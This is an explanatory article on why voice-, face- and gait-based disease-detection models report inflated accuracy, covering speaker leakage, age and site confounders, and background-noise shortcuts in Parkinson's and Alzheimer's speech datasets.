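# Why confident claims for AI that detects disease from voice, face and gait often fail to replicate, and what this teaches about claims for frontier models

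## How a biomarker model is built, scored and tested

A biomarker is a measurable trait that doctors or researchers use as a sign of a disease, such as blood sugar for diabetes. Because a phone can cheaply record a voice, a face or a walk, researchers have looked for biomarkers in these recordings and trained machine-learning models to predict a diagnosis from them. Such models exist for Parkinson's disease, dementia, COVID-19, depression and autism, often with reported accuracy above 90%. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies that used voice, gait, brain scans and other measurements, and found a median accuracy of 95.3%. It also cites figures that put specialists' accuracy in diagnosing Parkinson's at about 80 to 84%. The models are usually trained on clinicians' diagnoses, some of which are wrong, so the 95% figure may overstate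 how accurately they detect the disease.

Few of these models have reached routine care, and many lose accuracy on new people, at new clinics or with other devices. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, support their claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Those scores can mislead for some of the same reasons as biomarker results.

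### From a recording to a label

There are good physical reasons to expect some diseases to affect the voice. Parkinson's, for example, stiffens muscles, including those that produce speech. *SpeechDx*, a 2026 benchmark for clinical speech models, orders conditions by how directly they disturb speech, from those that impair the physical production of sound to those that act on mood, thought or the planning of sentences. The less directly a condition disturbs speech, the less reason there is to expect signs of it in a single held vowel.

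Participants in mPower, a Parkinson's study that people join through a phone app, record themselves saying "aaah" for ten seconds. The phone samples the sound 44,100 times a second, so each file holds 441,000 numbers, none of which means much alone. Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021), in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*, cut each recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computed acoustic properties of each window. They then summarised those properties over four-second stretches as averages, spreads and rates of change. The result was a table with 139 numbers, or features, in each row.

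Common voice features include jitter (how much the length of one vibration of the vocal folds differs from the next), shimmer (the same for loudness) and a family of coefficients that describe how sound energy spreads across the frequency range. The researchers attach a label to each row: case for a person with the condition, control for a person without it. They fill in missing values, put all features on a common scale, discard features that help little, and fit a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

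score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training finds the weights that best separate cases from controls. A new recording then goes through the same steps, and the model outputs "Parkinson's" if the recording's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Other classifiers replace the weighted sum with a more flexible method, such as hundreds of small decision trees, but they also compare a score with a threshold.

The classifier receives only numbers and labels, so it can use any numerical difference between the two groups to tell them apart, whether or not Parkinson's disease caused it. The same is true of models that start from the pixels of a photograph or from a motion sensor worn on the belt while walking.

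### What the scores mean

Sensitivity is the share of cases a test flags. If it flags 9 of 10 people with the disease, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of controls it clears. If it clears 90 of 100 healthy people, its specificity is 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and raising it does the opposite, so it is easy to improve either figure alone.

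The AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random control, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) used data from 30 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease, and 37 controls, which makes 30 × 37 = 1,110 pairs. Ranking everyone by age puts the patient above the control in 752 pairs, so the AUC of age is 752/1,110, or 0.68.

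An AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends also checking calibration (for example, whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the disease) and clinical usefulness (whether doctors make better decisions when they use the model).

None of these measures gives the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill, which is what the patient most wants to know. That chance depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them are ill.

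| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 people flagged are ill, about 8%. Statisticians call this share precision, and it follows from

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

In a study of 500 ill and 500 well people, the same test flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the well, which gives a precision of 90%. At 1% prevalence, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half of those flagged to be ill. The 8% precision at that prevalence is far below what a claim to detect a disease "with 90% accuracy" suggests, but the test can still be useful if follow-up is cheap and harmless, because the people it flags have eight times the usual risk.

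Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this problem especially well. Accuracy in the example is 90%, but a rule that calls everyone healthy would reach 99%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a smaller test set with only one positive case, where a model can reach 94.4% accuracy while its sensitivity depends entirely on that one person.

### How a good score can be wrong

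A model can memorise the data it trained on, so researchers test it on data they held back. When they have few patients, they usually use cross-validation. They might divide 100 people into five groups of 20, train on 80 people, test on the other 20, and repeat until each group has been the test set once.

When people contribute several recordings each, it matters how the recordings are divided between the training and test sets. A subject-wise split keeps all of one person's recordings in the same set. A record-wise split assigns each recording at random, so a woman's Monday recording can be in the training set and her Tuesday recording in the test set. A model can then classify the Tuesday recording correctly by recognising her voice, as Tougui and colleagues showed on the mPower data.

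This is leakage, in which a model or its builders get information they would not have in real use, which inflates the score. Leakage is well known in many sciences that use machine learning, and it can take subtler forms. For example, a researcher who picks the twenty features that best separate *all* the patients, and only then sets some patients aside for testing, has already used the test patients to build the model. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measures how much leakage inflates scores by comparing two evaluations that are identical except for the leak.

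A confounder is a factor, other than the condition itself, that differs between cases and controls and affects the data. In the COPD study it was age, which changes the voice and is also associated with the disease. The team that collected the recordings had reported average ages of 72.0 for patients and 72.1 for controls. Kafentzis and Arvaniti recalculated the averages per person and found that the patients were nearly eight years older. The original team had probably averaged over recordings, and one 80-year-old control had supplied 306 of the 1,246. Deleting age from the inputs would not have solved the problem, because several voice features change with age and can stand in for it.

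Researchers can check for a confounder's effect by scoring a trivial baseline, which is a model that doesn't receive the signal of interest. Here, the baseline received only a person's age and reached an AUC of 0.709. The best of the study's twelve models used 101 voice features plus age and sex and reached 0.741, but with 67 people that difference is well within the noise. If a paper had reported only the 0.741, it would have looked like evidence for a voice test.

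Kafentzis and Arvaniti then repeatedly drew sets of about 24 patients, each paired with a control within two years of their age. On those sets, the age-only model's AUC fell to 0.531, close to chance, while a model using only voice features still had an AUC of 0.717. Voice therefore does seem to carry some information beyond age. How much is uncertain, because the interval runs from 0.552 to 0.859 and only this one of the twelve models clearly beat age on the matched sets. Participants also used their own phones, so differences in recording conditions could still explain part of the result.

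Confounders often create shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in one dataset without reflecting the condition, such as a ventilation hum in the clinic where all the patients made their recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for such cues by removing the speech. From an archive of recordings of people who stutter, they kept only the stretches in which nobody was talking and trained a model to predict the recording site. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89. In TORGO, a dataset on dysarthria (speech impaired by poor muscle control), one standard set of features separated patients from controls better on silence (0.90) than on the full recordings (0.82). TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set of one-fifth contains about three people, and the exact figures are not very reliable. A model can therefore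 score well on these datasets without speech, though Jouaiti and Ma do not conclude that speech is uninformative.

External validation means testing a finished model on data collected independently, from other people and usually at other places. Pinto Neto and Pinho describe a Parkinson's model that used laboratory measurements and had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation but 0.72 on patients from the University of Pennsylvania. They do not count a held-back part of the original dataset as external, however large, and by that standard only 20 of the 264 studies they reviewed had an external test. Ten of those allowed a direct comparison of internal and external scores, and the external score was lower in eight and higher in two. The review drew mainly on well-cited papers, so these proportions may not hold for the whole literature.

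### Three meanings of "it replicates"

The question of whether a result replicates can mean any of three things, and *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) gave each a name.

- Technical replication: does the same code on the same data give the same score?
- Statistical replication: does the score hold when only chance has changed? The 2019 paper has in mind new random seeds or new splits of the data. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) sets the more demanding test of new patients from the same population, and that is the sense that matters most for a diagnostic claim.
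- Conceptual replication: does the finding hold in other hospitals, with patients of other ages and backgrounds? Real use belongs here too, with its cheap phones, noisy kitchens and low prevalence.

Different tests expose different faults. If a model owes its score to a record-wise split, technical replication will reproduce the score exactly, but the model will fail on new people. A model that relies on the hum in the clinic will pass both technical replication and a test on new people recorded in the same room, so only a test at another site will expose the fault. A result can therefore be replicated even when the model detects no disease.

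Even the technical check is often impossible. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare and estimated that 74% used private data or shared no code. The true figure is probably lower, because their keyword search missed many public datasets. In a hand-checked sample of 30 papers, half used public data, whereas the search had found only a third. Wu and colleagues also mention a counterargument about conceptual replication, that a model can be valuable in the population it suits even if it fails elsewhere. This is a fair defence of a hospital's own tool, but not of a general claim to detect a disease from the voice.

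### Why voice, face and gait are prone to trouble

One difficulty is that researchers often have far more measurements per person than people. Speech researchers typically extract hundreds or thousands of features per person from databases of tens or hundreds of patients (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021, *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*). A photograph has millions of pixels, and a wearable sensor takes tens or hundreds of readings a second. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (Niemelä, von Bonsdorff and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,923 acoustic features and a training set of 108 people. If none of those features were related to dementia, about 346 would still be expected to differ between people with and without dementia at the usual 5% significance level.

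More features also leave more of the possible combinations unseen. If each feature could only be high or low, ten features would allow 1,024 combinations and thirty would allow over a billion. A sample of 108 people can cover at most 108 of them. Berisha and colleagues call the empty regions blind spots. Two models can agree on every patient in the study but disagree about most people who fall into a blind spot, and the data can't show which model is right. Small test sets also make accuracy estimates unreliable. In a study of depression and brain scans that Berisha and colleagues cite, accuracies on test sets of 20 people ranged from 35% to 95%. For small samples, they advise choosing a few features in advance, on medical grounds. In the COPD data, fourteen classical measures of voice quality did about as well as a set of 55 features.

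The other difficulty is that the signal carries much besides the disease. A photograph of a face also reflects the person's age and sex, the lighting and the camera. A voice or a walk can identify the person. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, found that depression models did much better when the same speakers appeared in training and test data. Tougui and colleagues describe an analysis by Saeb and colleagues in which a model had to recognise six everyday activities from the phone motion of 30 people. Its error was about 2% when the test included people from the training set, and between 7% and 27% when it did not.

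Disease can change speech less than other sources of variation do. *A Chinese Heart Failure Status Speech Database with Universal and Personalised Classification* (2025) compares patients' speech before and after a hospital stay and finds that the change within a patient was smaller than the ordinary differences between patients. Berisha and colleagues cite work reporting that many common speech features also vary considerably from day to day, even when a person in stable health is recorded on the same device in the same room.

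The microphone also affects accuracy. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (Ewert, Putze and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by filtering studio recordings to sound as if each of 20 smartphones had made them. The models' average of sensitivity and specificity was about 84% on the original recordings. It fell by around 2.6 percentage points on a typical phone and by up to 12.5 on the worst, which muffles sound between 0.5 and 2 kilohertz. Extra training to make the models less sensitive to microphone differences recovered up to 62% of the loss on phones they had not been trained on. This training would not fix a study in which patients recorded on the clinic's device and controls on their own, because a model could tell the two groups apart by the microphone alone.

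## Parkinson's disease from a sustained vowel

Recording a sustained vowel, such as the "aaah" in mPower, requires no reading or memory, and the task is much the same in every language. Parkinson's can make the held note breathy, rough or unsteady in pitch. In *Suitability of dysphonia measurements for telemonitoring of Parkinson's disease* (2009), Little, McSharry and colleagues cite research in which about 90% of patients had some vocal impairment, which may be one of the earliest signs of the disease.

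Little and colleagues wanted to know which acoustic measures would be useful for monitoring patients at home. They recorded 31 people, 23 of them with Parkinson's, in a sound-treated booth, about six times each, for a total of 195 recordings. They calculated 17 measures, dropped seven that nearly duplicated others, and tried all 1,023 possible combinations of the remaining ten. The best combination used four measures and was right 91.4% of the time. They also pointed out that about three-quarters of the recordings came from patients, so labelling every recording "Parkinson's" would be right 75.4% of the time.

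The dataset became public in 2008, and Ge, Lueck and colleagues (2023), in *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?*, counted about 900 citations of it by the end of 2021. They also listed 18 papers that classified held vowels, many of them using these 195 recordings. Fifteen reported an accuracy above 90%, and one reported 100%. The list may not be typical of all the work on the dataset, because it came from a quick search and high scores are more likely to be published.

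Little and colleagues listed each participant's age and sex. The patients were older than the controls on average (67.8 years against 60.3) and more often men (16 of 23, against three of eight). Some patients had been diagnosed that year, while one had lived with the disease for 28 years. Sakar, Serbes and Sakar (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of vocal features in early telediagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, argue that mixing early and late patients makes the high scores unrealistic, because a test for early diagnosis would mostly be used on people with mild symptoms.

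### Recognising the speaker

The most damaging fault in many of these studies is the record-wise split. If a researcher divides the 195 recordings at random into ten groups for cross-validation, the chance that all six recordings from one speaker land in the same group is about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Almost every test recording then has others by the same speaker in the training set, so a model that only recognised speakers could score close to 100%.

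Other ways of dividing the recordings at random have the same problem. If the researcher holds back 30% of them, the chance that a held-back recording's five companions from the same person are all held back too is still only about 1 in 400. Little and colleagues used bootstrap resampling, which draws a training set of 195 recordings at random, with repeats. They don't describe keeping each person's recordings together, and if they drew recordings individually, more than 99% of those left out would have had a companion in the training set.

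Tougui and colleagues measured the effect on mPower, the phone-app study. They took two recordings per person, matched patients and controls by age and sex, and left out recordings patients made after taking their medication. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, had an accuracy of about 73.5% in record-wise cross-validation and 62 to 63% in subject-wise cross-validation. Even with only two recordings per person, record-wise splitting raised measured accuracy by more than ten points.

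They had also set aside a third of the participants for a final test. On those people, the same classifier scored close to chance, roughly 20 points below its record-wise estimate and about ten points below its subject-wise estimate. Splitting by person therefore reduced the overestimate but did not remove it. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored over 25 points below its record-wise estimate and about 3 points below its subject-wise estimate.

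When Tougui and colleagues instead set aside a random third of the *recordings*, the final test result was within about two points of the record-wise estimate. A held-out test set is no protection if it contains the same speakers as the training data. This mistake is common. Tougui and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues, which found that 45% of 62 papers using cross-validation had split by record. The papers that split by person reported error rates more than twice as high as those that split by record.

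*Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease* (Ozbolt, Moro-Velazquez and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on three datasets. The first contained 91 Spanish speakers from Madrid and the second contained 50 Italian speakers from Bari, all recorded under controlled conditions. The third contained 670 mPower participants, half of them patients, selected so that the two groups matched in age. The table gives the accuracy of a random forest on the "aaah" recordings, using one of the study's two sets of features.

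| Dataset | Subject-wise | Record-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 72.2% | 85.4% |
| Bari | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| mPower | 62.4% | 75.4% |

The Bari score had almost no room to rise. Ozbolt and colleagues also found that the Bari models relied mainly on measures of voice quality, whereas the other models relied more on features that work well for recognising speakers. An ear, nose and throat specialist rated the voices without knowing the diagnoses, and heard a clear difference between patients and controls in the Madrid and Bari recordings but a much smaller one in a sample of 100 from mPower. Even so, a score of 99% on 50 people should be treated with caution, and Ozbolt and colleagues list the microphone and recording environment among the factors they did not test.

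### Good scores from random numbers

Small datasets can inflate accuracy even when no speaker is in both the training and test sets. Ozbolt and colleagues replaced the 339 features of each recording with random numbers between 0 and 1, kept the real diagnoses and ran the subject-wise test again. Accuracy should have been near 50%, but it was 63 to 73% on the Bari recordings, depending on the vowel, and 62 to 68% on those from Madrid. On the much larger mPower selection it was 57%.

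They took the idea from a letter by Rusz and colleagues about a model for essential tremor, another movement disorder. That model used 6,139 features on a sample of 58 and had a reported AUC of 0.97. Rusz and colleagues replaced the features with random numbers and still got an AUC of 0.90.

With hundreds of random features and a few dozen people, some features will correlate with the diagnoses by chance. Correlations that exist only in the training data would not carry over to the test data. But Ozbolt and colleagues had tried thousands of combinations of settings for the random forest and, as is common with small datasets, reported the one with the highest *test* accuracy. Choosing settings this way lets the test data influence the model, which is a form of leakage.

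To remove it, they chose the settings on one group of people and tested the model on another. Random numbers then scored between 49% and 58% on the two small datasets. Scores with real features also fell, by about eight points on the Madrid recordings and two to six on the Bari recordings. On mPower, real features scored only 58 to 60%, compared with 55% for random numbers.

### Removing the faults one at a time

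Ge and colleagues rebuilt three published models with reported accuracies of 93.8%, 99.0% and 99.1%. They ran them on the 195 recordings and on about 59,000 from mPower, then corrected the data in stages. They first kept each person's recordings together, then discarded recordings until patients and controls had equal numbers, and then paired each patient with a control of the same sex and a similar age. These are the results for the model with a published accuracy of 99.0%, which used support vector machines.

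| Data | Accuracy, 195 recordings | AUC, 195 recordings | Accuracy, mPower | AUC, mPower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.5% | 0.98 | 74.9% | 0.81 |
| Speakers kept apart | 76.7% | 0.66 | 69.3% | 0.73 |
| Equal numbers as well | 62.5% | 0.67 | 66.7% | 0.73 |
| Age and sex matched as well | 62.3% | 0.69 | 54.7% | 0.57 |

Accuracy across the three models fell by about 30 points on average on the 195 recordings and 19 on mPower. Smaller samples explain little of this drop. When Ge and colleagues discarded the same number of recordings at random and left the faults in place, accuracy fell by only about five points on the 195 recordings and one on mPower.

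The 30-point figure exaggerates the loss of skill, though. Always answering "Parkinson's" scores 75.4% on the original data but only 50% with equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers, so much of the drop from 76.7% to 62.5% reflects the lower score for guessing. The AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of patients, fell from 0.98 to 0.66 once no speaker was in both the training and test data, and hardly changed afterwards. Recognising speakers therefore accounts for nearly all of the inflation on this dataset.

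A more recent paper, *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* (Omodunbi, Olawade and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily the 75.4% can mislead. It criticises record-wise splits and divides the same 195 recordings by person. Its model classified seven of nine test subjects correctly, an accuracy of 77.8%, which the paper calls realistic. But seven of the nine had Parkinson's, so answering "Parkinson's" every time would have given the same accuracy. Counted by recording, the model scored 84.7% against 76.3% for that rule, but the 59 recordings came from only nine people.

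Ge and colleagues also claim that removing the faults helps a model learn the disease. They built a test set of 100 people, ten with Parkinson's, to resemble the general population more closely. Models scored 43 to 46% on it when trained on uncorrected data and 52 to 59% when trained on corrected data. This is weak evidence, because a rule that calls everyone healthy would score 90%, and the AUCs did not improve, as they acknowledge. Patients had supplied most of the uncorrected recordings, so the models trained on them probably just labelled too many people as having Parkinson's.

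### Age in the mPower data

On mPower, matching patients and controls by age and sex lowered the AUC more than separating the speakers did. Matching cut the AUC in the table from 0.73 to 0.57. Before matching, the speakers' average age was 64 across patient recordings and 41 across control recordings.

That gap results from how people joined. Anyone with an iPhone could take part, participants reported their own diagnoses, and nobody supervised the recordings. Young people are more likely to sign up for such a study, while the organisers probably tried to reach patients, who are mostly older. Among the participants who met Ozbolt and colleagues' entry criteria, patients averaged 60.1 years and controls 33.5.

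Ozbolt and colleagues tested the effect of age. Starting from their matched selection, they swapped people to create average age gaps of about 4, 8, 12 and 16 years. Accuracy rose as the gap widened and was highest with the full gap of 26.6 years. They noticed the same pattern in other teams' work on mPower. Studies that balanced the ages rarely reported accuracy above 72%, while most of the others reported over 90%.

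None of these models received age as an input but, as in the COPD study, voice features could stand in for it.

### The Bridge2AI audit

*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check for age so far. It audits a newer collection, the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, which is supported by the US National Institutes of Health and covers 833 people from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The formal audit came after trainees at a summer school at Emory University, who had no experience of voice research, noticed the dataset's age problem within hours.

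Shukla and colleagues compared 106 people with Parkinson's and 147 controls on eight speaking tasks, including holding a vowel, reading a passage aloud, describing a picture and repeating "pataka". Their model was an audio spectrogram transformer, a neural network that treats sound as a picture of how much energy it has at each frequency over time, with 86.4 million adjustable weights. Its developers had trained it on two million general audio clips, and Shukla and colleagues trained it further on recordings of the patients and controls. They split the data by person, so the model could not benefit from recognising a speaker.

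The patients averaged 72.3 years old and the controls 44.8. As a baseline, Shukla and colleagues trained a simple model on age alone, using the same splits. Its AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.843 for the audio model. The difference could be chance, but the audio model clearly did no better than age alone, even though its score would look respectable if reported without that baseline.

They then narrowed the comparison.

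| People compared | Number | AUC, age alone | AUC, audio model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 252 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Ages 55 to 85 | 151 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| Ages 60 to 80 | 129 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| Ages 60 to 80, audio model retrained on them | 129 | 0.555 | 0.798 |
| Ages 60 to 80, US only | 84 | not reported | 0.726 |
| Ages 60 to 80, US only, matched pairs | 56 | 0.504 | 0.760 |

Among people aged 60 to 80, patients and controls differed in average age by only 1.4 years. Age alone was close to useless for telling them apart, and age and sex together did slightly worse, at 0.552, but the audio model still reached 0.787. The 95% interval for its lead over age alone runs from 0.089 to 0.361, which is good evidence that the model detects something besides age.

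The model might still have learned patterns from the full dataset that happened to help in this age range, so Shukla and colleagues trained a new copy on the 129 people alone. The result was about the same, 0.798. But scores varied widely across the five rounds of cross-validation, from 0.667 to 0.889, as expected when such a large network learns from so few people.

Country was another confounder. All 62 Canadians in the comparison had Parkinson's and every control was American, so anything typical of the Canadian recordings, such as a microphone or a room, would have identified a patient. Restricting the comparison to Americans lowered the AUC for people aged 60 to 80 to 0.726, which Shukla and colleagues consider their least confounded estimate. They give no confidence interval, but a standard approximation for 39 patients and 45 controls gives a margin of error of about ±0.11. Matching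 28 of those patients with controls of similar age and the same sex ratio gave an AUC of 0.760, with a confidence interval from 0.628 to 0.877. Given those margins, the difference between the two AUCs means little.

Some of the study's remaining problems suggest that even 0.726 is too high. Shukla and colleagues used the test participants to decide when to stop training, which favours the audio model. Country is only a rough stand-in for site, so differences among the American clinics could still help the model. The researchers also did not account for medication, severity or ethnicity, and all the participants spoke English.

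Missing recordings may also give away information. When the team used every available speaking task instead of eight, the AUC jumped to 0.942. They suspect that the pattern of completed and skipped tasks revealed who was old or ill. The eight-task results could have the same problem to a smaller degree.

The model was also sensitive to how software converts sound into pictures. Its AUC was only 0.618 on an earlier release of the data, which had the same kind of recordings processed differently. Shukla and colleagues attribute the drop to the processing, since nearly everyone in the earlier release is also in the newer one. But that test compared 61 patients with 381 people without Parkinson's, and the newer release has only 148 healthy controls, so most of the 381 must have come from outside that control group. Many of them probably had other conditions that affect the voice, which would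 make the comparison harder and may explain some of the drop.

The audit could not establish whether the recordings contain any signal of dementia. Age alone had an AUC of 0.905, and the audio model had 0.895. Between ages 60 and 80, the audio model had an AUC of 0.809 and age alone had 0.598, but all 70 Canadians were again patients, and only two American patients fell in that age range. The model could therefore have reached 0.809 largely by distinguishing Canadian recordings from American ones. The dementia result also does not independently confirm the age problem found for Parkinson's, because both comparisons used the same controls.

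Few researchers had run such checks before. Shukla and colleagues looked at 13 published studies of Parkinson's and the voice. Seven reported the ages of both patients and controls, and none tested how well age or sex alone predicted the diagnosis. They recommend that every study report ages, score such a baseline on the same data splits, and give a separate result for a narrow age range, all of which takes very little computing.

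### What survives

The voice does seem to carry a sign of Parkinson's, but a much weaker one than the published accuracies suggest. Besides the audit, a test by Ozbolt and colleagues offers some independent support. They trained models on the Madrid recordings and applied them to the Bari recordings, where accuracy reached 83.8% on the best vowels. The Bari patients and controls had almost the same average age (67.2 and 67.1), and a confounder would have to work the same way in both cities to produce this result. Models trained on the Bari recordings failed on the Madrid ones, reaching at most 55.9%, even though they had scored about 99% on Bari data. Ozbolt and colleagues suggest that the Madrid models generalized better because they were trained on more recordings, and that the Bari patients' voices were more obviously affected and so easier to classify.

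If that is right, the signal is strongest in people whose voices have already changed noticeably. The mPower results fit this explanation. When ages were matched and no speaker appeared in both the training and test data, the three models that Ge and colleagues rebuilt had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.57 on mPower. Poor recordings and wrong self-reported diagnoses could explain part of these low scores, so mPower does not prove that phones can't pick up the signal, although a screening app would have to work with the same kind of noisy recordings.

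Screening would also face low prevalence, because only about 1% of people over 60 have Parkinson's. At its chosen threshold, the Bridge2AI model flagged 68% of patients and cleared 78% of controls. At those rates, screening 1,000 people over 60 would flag about 7 of the 10 patients and about 216 healthy people, so only 3% of those flagged would have the disease. The true figure would probably be lower, because most of the controls were much younger, and healthy older people's voices are easier to mistake for patients' voices.

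Little and colleagues instead wanted to follow known patients from home. Such a model does not have to find one patient among a hundred strangers, and it can compare each person with their own earlier recordings, which removes many differences in age, sex and accent. But it has to detect change within one person, which a score for separating patients from controls does not measure.

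## Alzheimer's disease from recordings in which nobody speaks

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, weakens memory, attention and the ability to find words. Holding a vowel requires little of these abilities, so dementia researchers usually ask people to talk freely and look for signs such as long pauses, vague words and repetition. Most studies in English have used one set of recordings, the Pitt corpus, or data derived from it.

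### The Pitt corpus

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh enrolled participants between 1983 and 1988 and tested them yearly. Participants had to be over 44, have at least seven years of education and initially score at least 10 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. TalkBank, the online archive that distributes the corpus, lists 208 people with dementia, 104 controls and 85 people with an unknown diagnosis.

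An interviewer showed each participant a drawing of a kitchen, known as the "Cookie Theft" picture, and asked what was going on in it. Patients also did three other language tasks, but controls did only this one, so comparisons between the groups depend on it. *Beyond Individual Features* counts 552 descriptions by 292 people, including 309 descriptions by people with dementia. The average description lasts 70 seconds.

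Researchers could get the corpus without recruiting anyone, and it came with manual transcripts. The diagnoses were also unusually well founded. According to *Deep language space neural network for classifying mild cognitive impairment*, the Pittsburgh team based them on about five years of follow-up and on autopsies of participants who died. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues counted 543 papers that had cited the corpus by then.

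However, the patients and controls were not well matched. The average age was 71.3 across patients' descriptions and 64.2 across controls'. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. This imbalance is smaller than the one in the Bridge2AI dementia comparison, but still serious. Controls also had more education, 14.0 years against 12.2 in the selection that *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* used.

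Later organisers tried to correct this. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, launched the public ADReSS competition with recordings from 78 patients and 78 controls, balanced by age and sex. They also removed background noise and evened out the volume. Its successor, ADReSSo, described in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021), had 122 patients and 115 controls and required entrants to work without manual transcripts. The full corpus now exists in an original and a cleaned version. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that papers often don't specify which one they used. Published scores are hard to compare as a result, because the two versions can give very different results.

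### The silence experiment

Liu and colleagues used the timings in the manual transcripts to cut the original recordings into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. They kept one recording per person, so that no speaker was in both the training and test data. They then trained wav2vec 2.0, a neural network already trained on unlabelled speech, to separate patients from controls. For comparison, they used Mandarin descriptions of the same picture by 120 patients and 173 controls, whom another team had recruited at a Shanghai hospital.

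The network was right 97.2% of the time on full recordings from the original Pitt corpus. This looked suspicious because the same method scored 81.0% on the Mandarin recordings, 80.7% on the cleaned Pitt recordings from ADReSS, and 77.7% on those from ADReSSo.

Next, Liu and colleagues trained the network on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is confused, but a model trained only on participants' speech could not have learned that. However, they seem to have tested on interviewer clips from every session, including sessions whose participant speech was used for training. The network could therefore have matched some clips to sessions by their background sound, without learning any general difference between patients and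 controls.

The silence test avoids this problem because it used different people for training and testing. Liu and colleagues joined all the silences in each recording into one clip and trained a new network on the first 35 seconds. It was 98.9% accurate, which was higher than with speech. They then repeated the experiments after removing steady background noise and setting all recordings to the same peak volume.

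| Audio used | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

About 63% of the people in the Pitt selection had Alzheimer's, so classifying them from the cleaned silences worked no better than answering "Alzheimer's" every time. Classifying people from the Mandarin silences worked no better than the equivalent rule, which would score 59% on the full set of speakers.

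Accuracy collapsed when noise was removed from the clips, even though their length stayed the same. The network must therefore have relied mainly on background sound, which evidently differed between patients' and controls' recordings, rather than on the length of the silences. That length could in principle have been a real sign of the disease, since patients with dementia pause more. A simpler classifier that used standard acoustic features also detected the difference in background sound, with 87.6% accuracy on the Pitt silences and 55.5% on the Mandarin ones. Nobody has established the cause, but patients and controls may have sat in different rooms or been recorded on different machines.

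Splitting the data by subject does not expose this fault. It may also have affected earlier research. Liu and colleagues list four studies that used the original recordings, with scores from about 82% to 94%, and four that used only the cleaned challenge audio, with accuracies from about 73% to 79%.

Cleaning might also have removed real signs of disease, in which case the drop from 97.2% to 82.0% would overstate the effect of the noise. Liu and colleagues argue against this, noting that cleaning barely changed the Mandarin scores. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, since recordings with less noise would change less anyway. The 82% is still well above 63%, and age can't fully explain the difference, because the network did about as well on the challenge datasets, where the organisers had balanced the ages.

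### Whether cleaning the audio is enough

Some of the shortcut may remain after cleaning. Liu and colleagues' network scored 61.3% on silences from ADReSSo, which the organisers had already cleaned. Guessing would score about 51%, because patients and controls were nearly equal in number.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) independently found the same problem. Its models used only the parts of the ADReSSo training recordings that speech-detection software had marked as non-speech, and reached an average AUC of up to 0.66. Neither the organisers' cleaning nor two further methods reliably lowered the score, and one method raised it. The software may have missed a little speech, but the score may also be due to the file format. The original recordings are MP3 files in two encoding modes with different levels of background noise, and one mode occurs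 only among controls.

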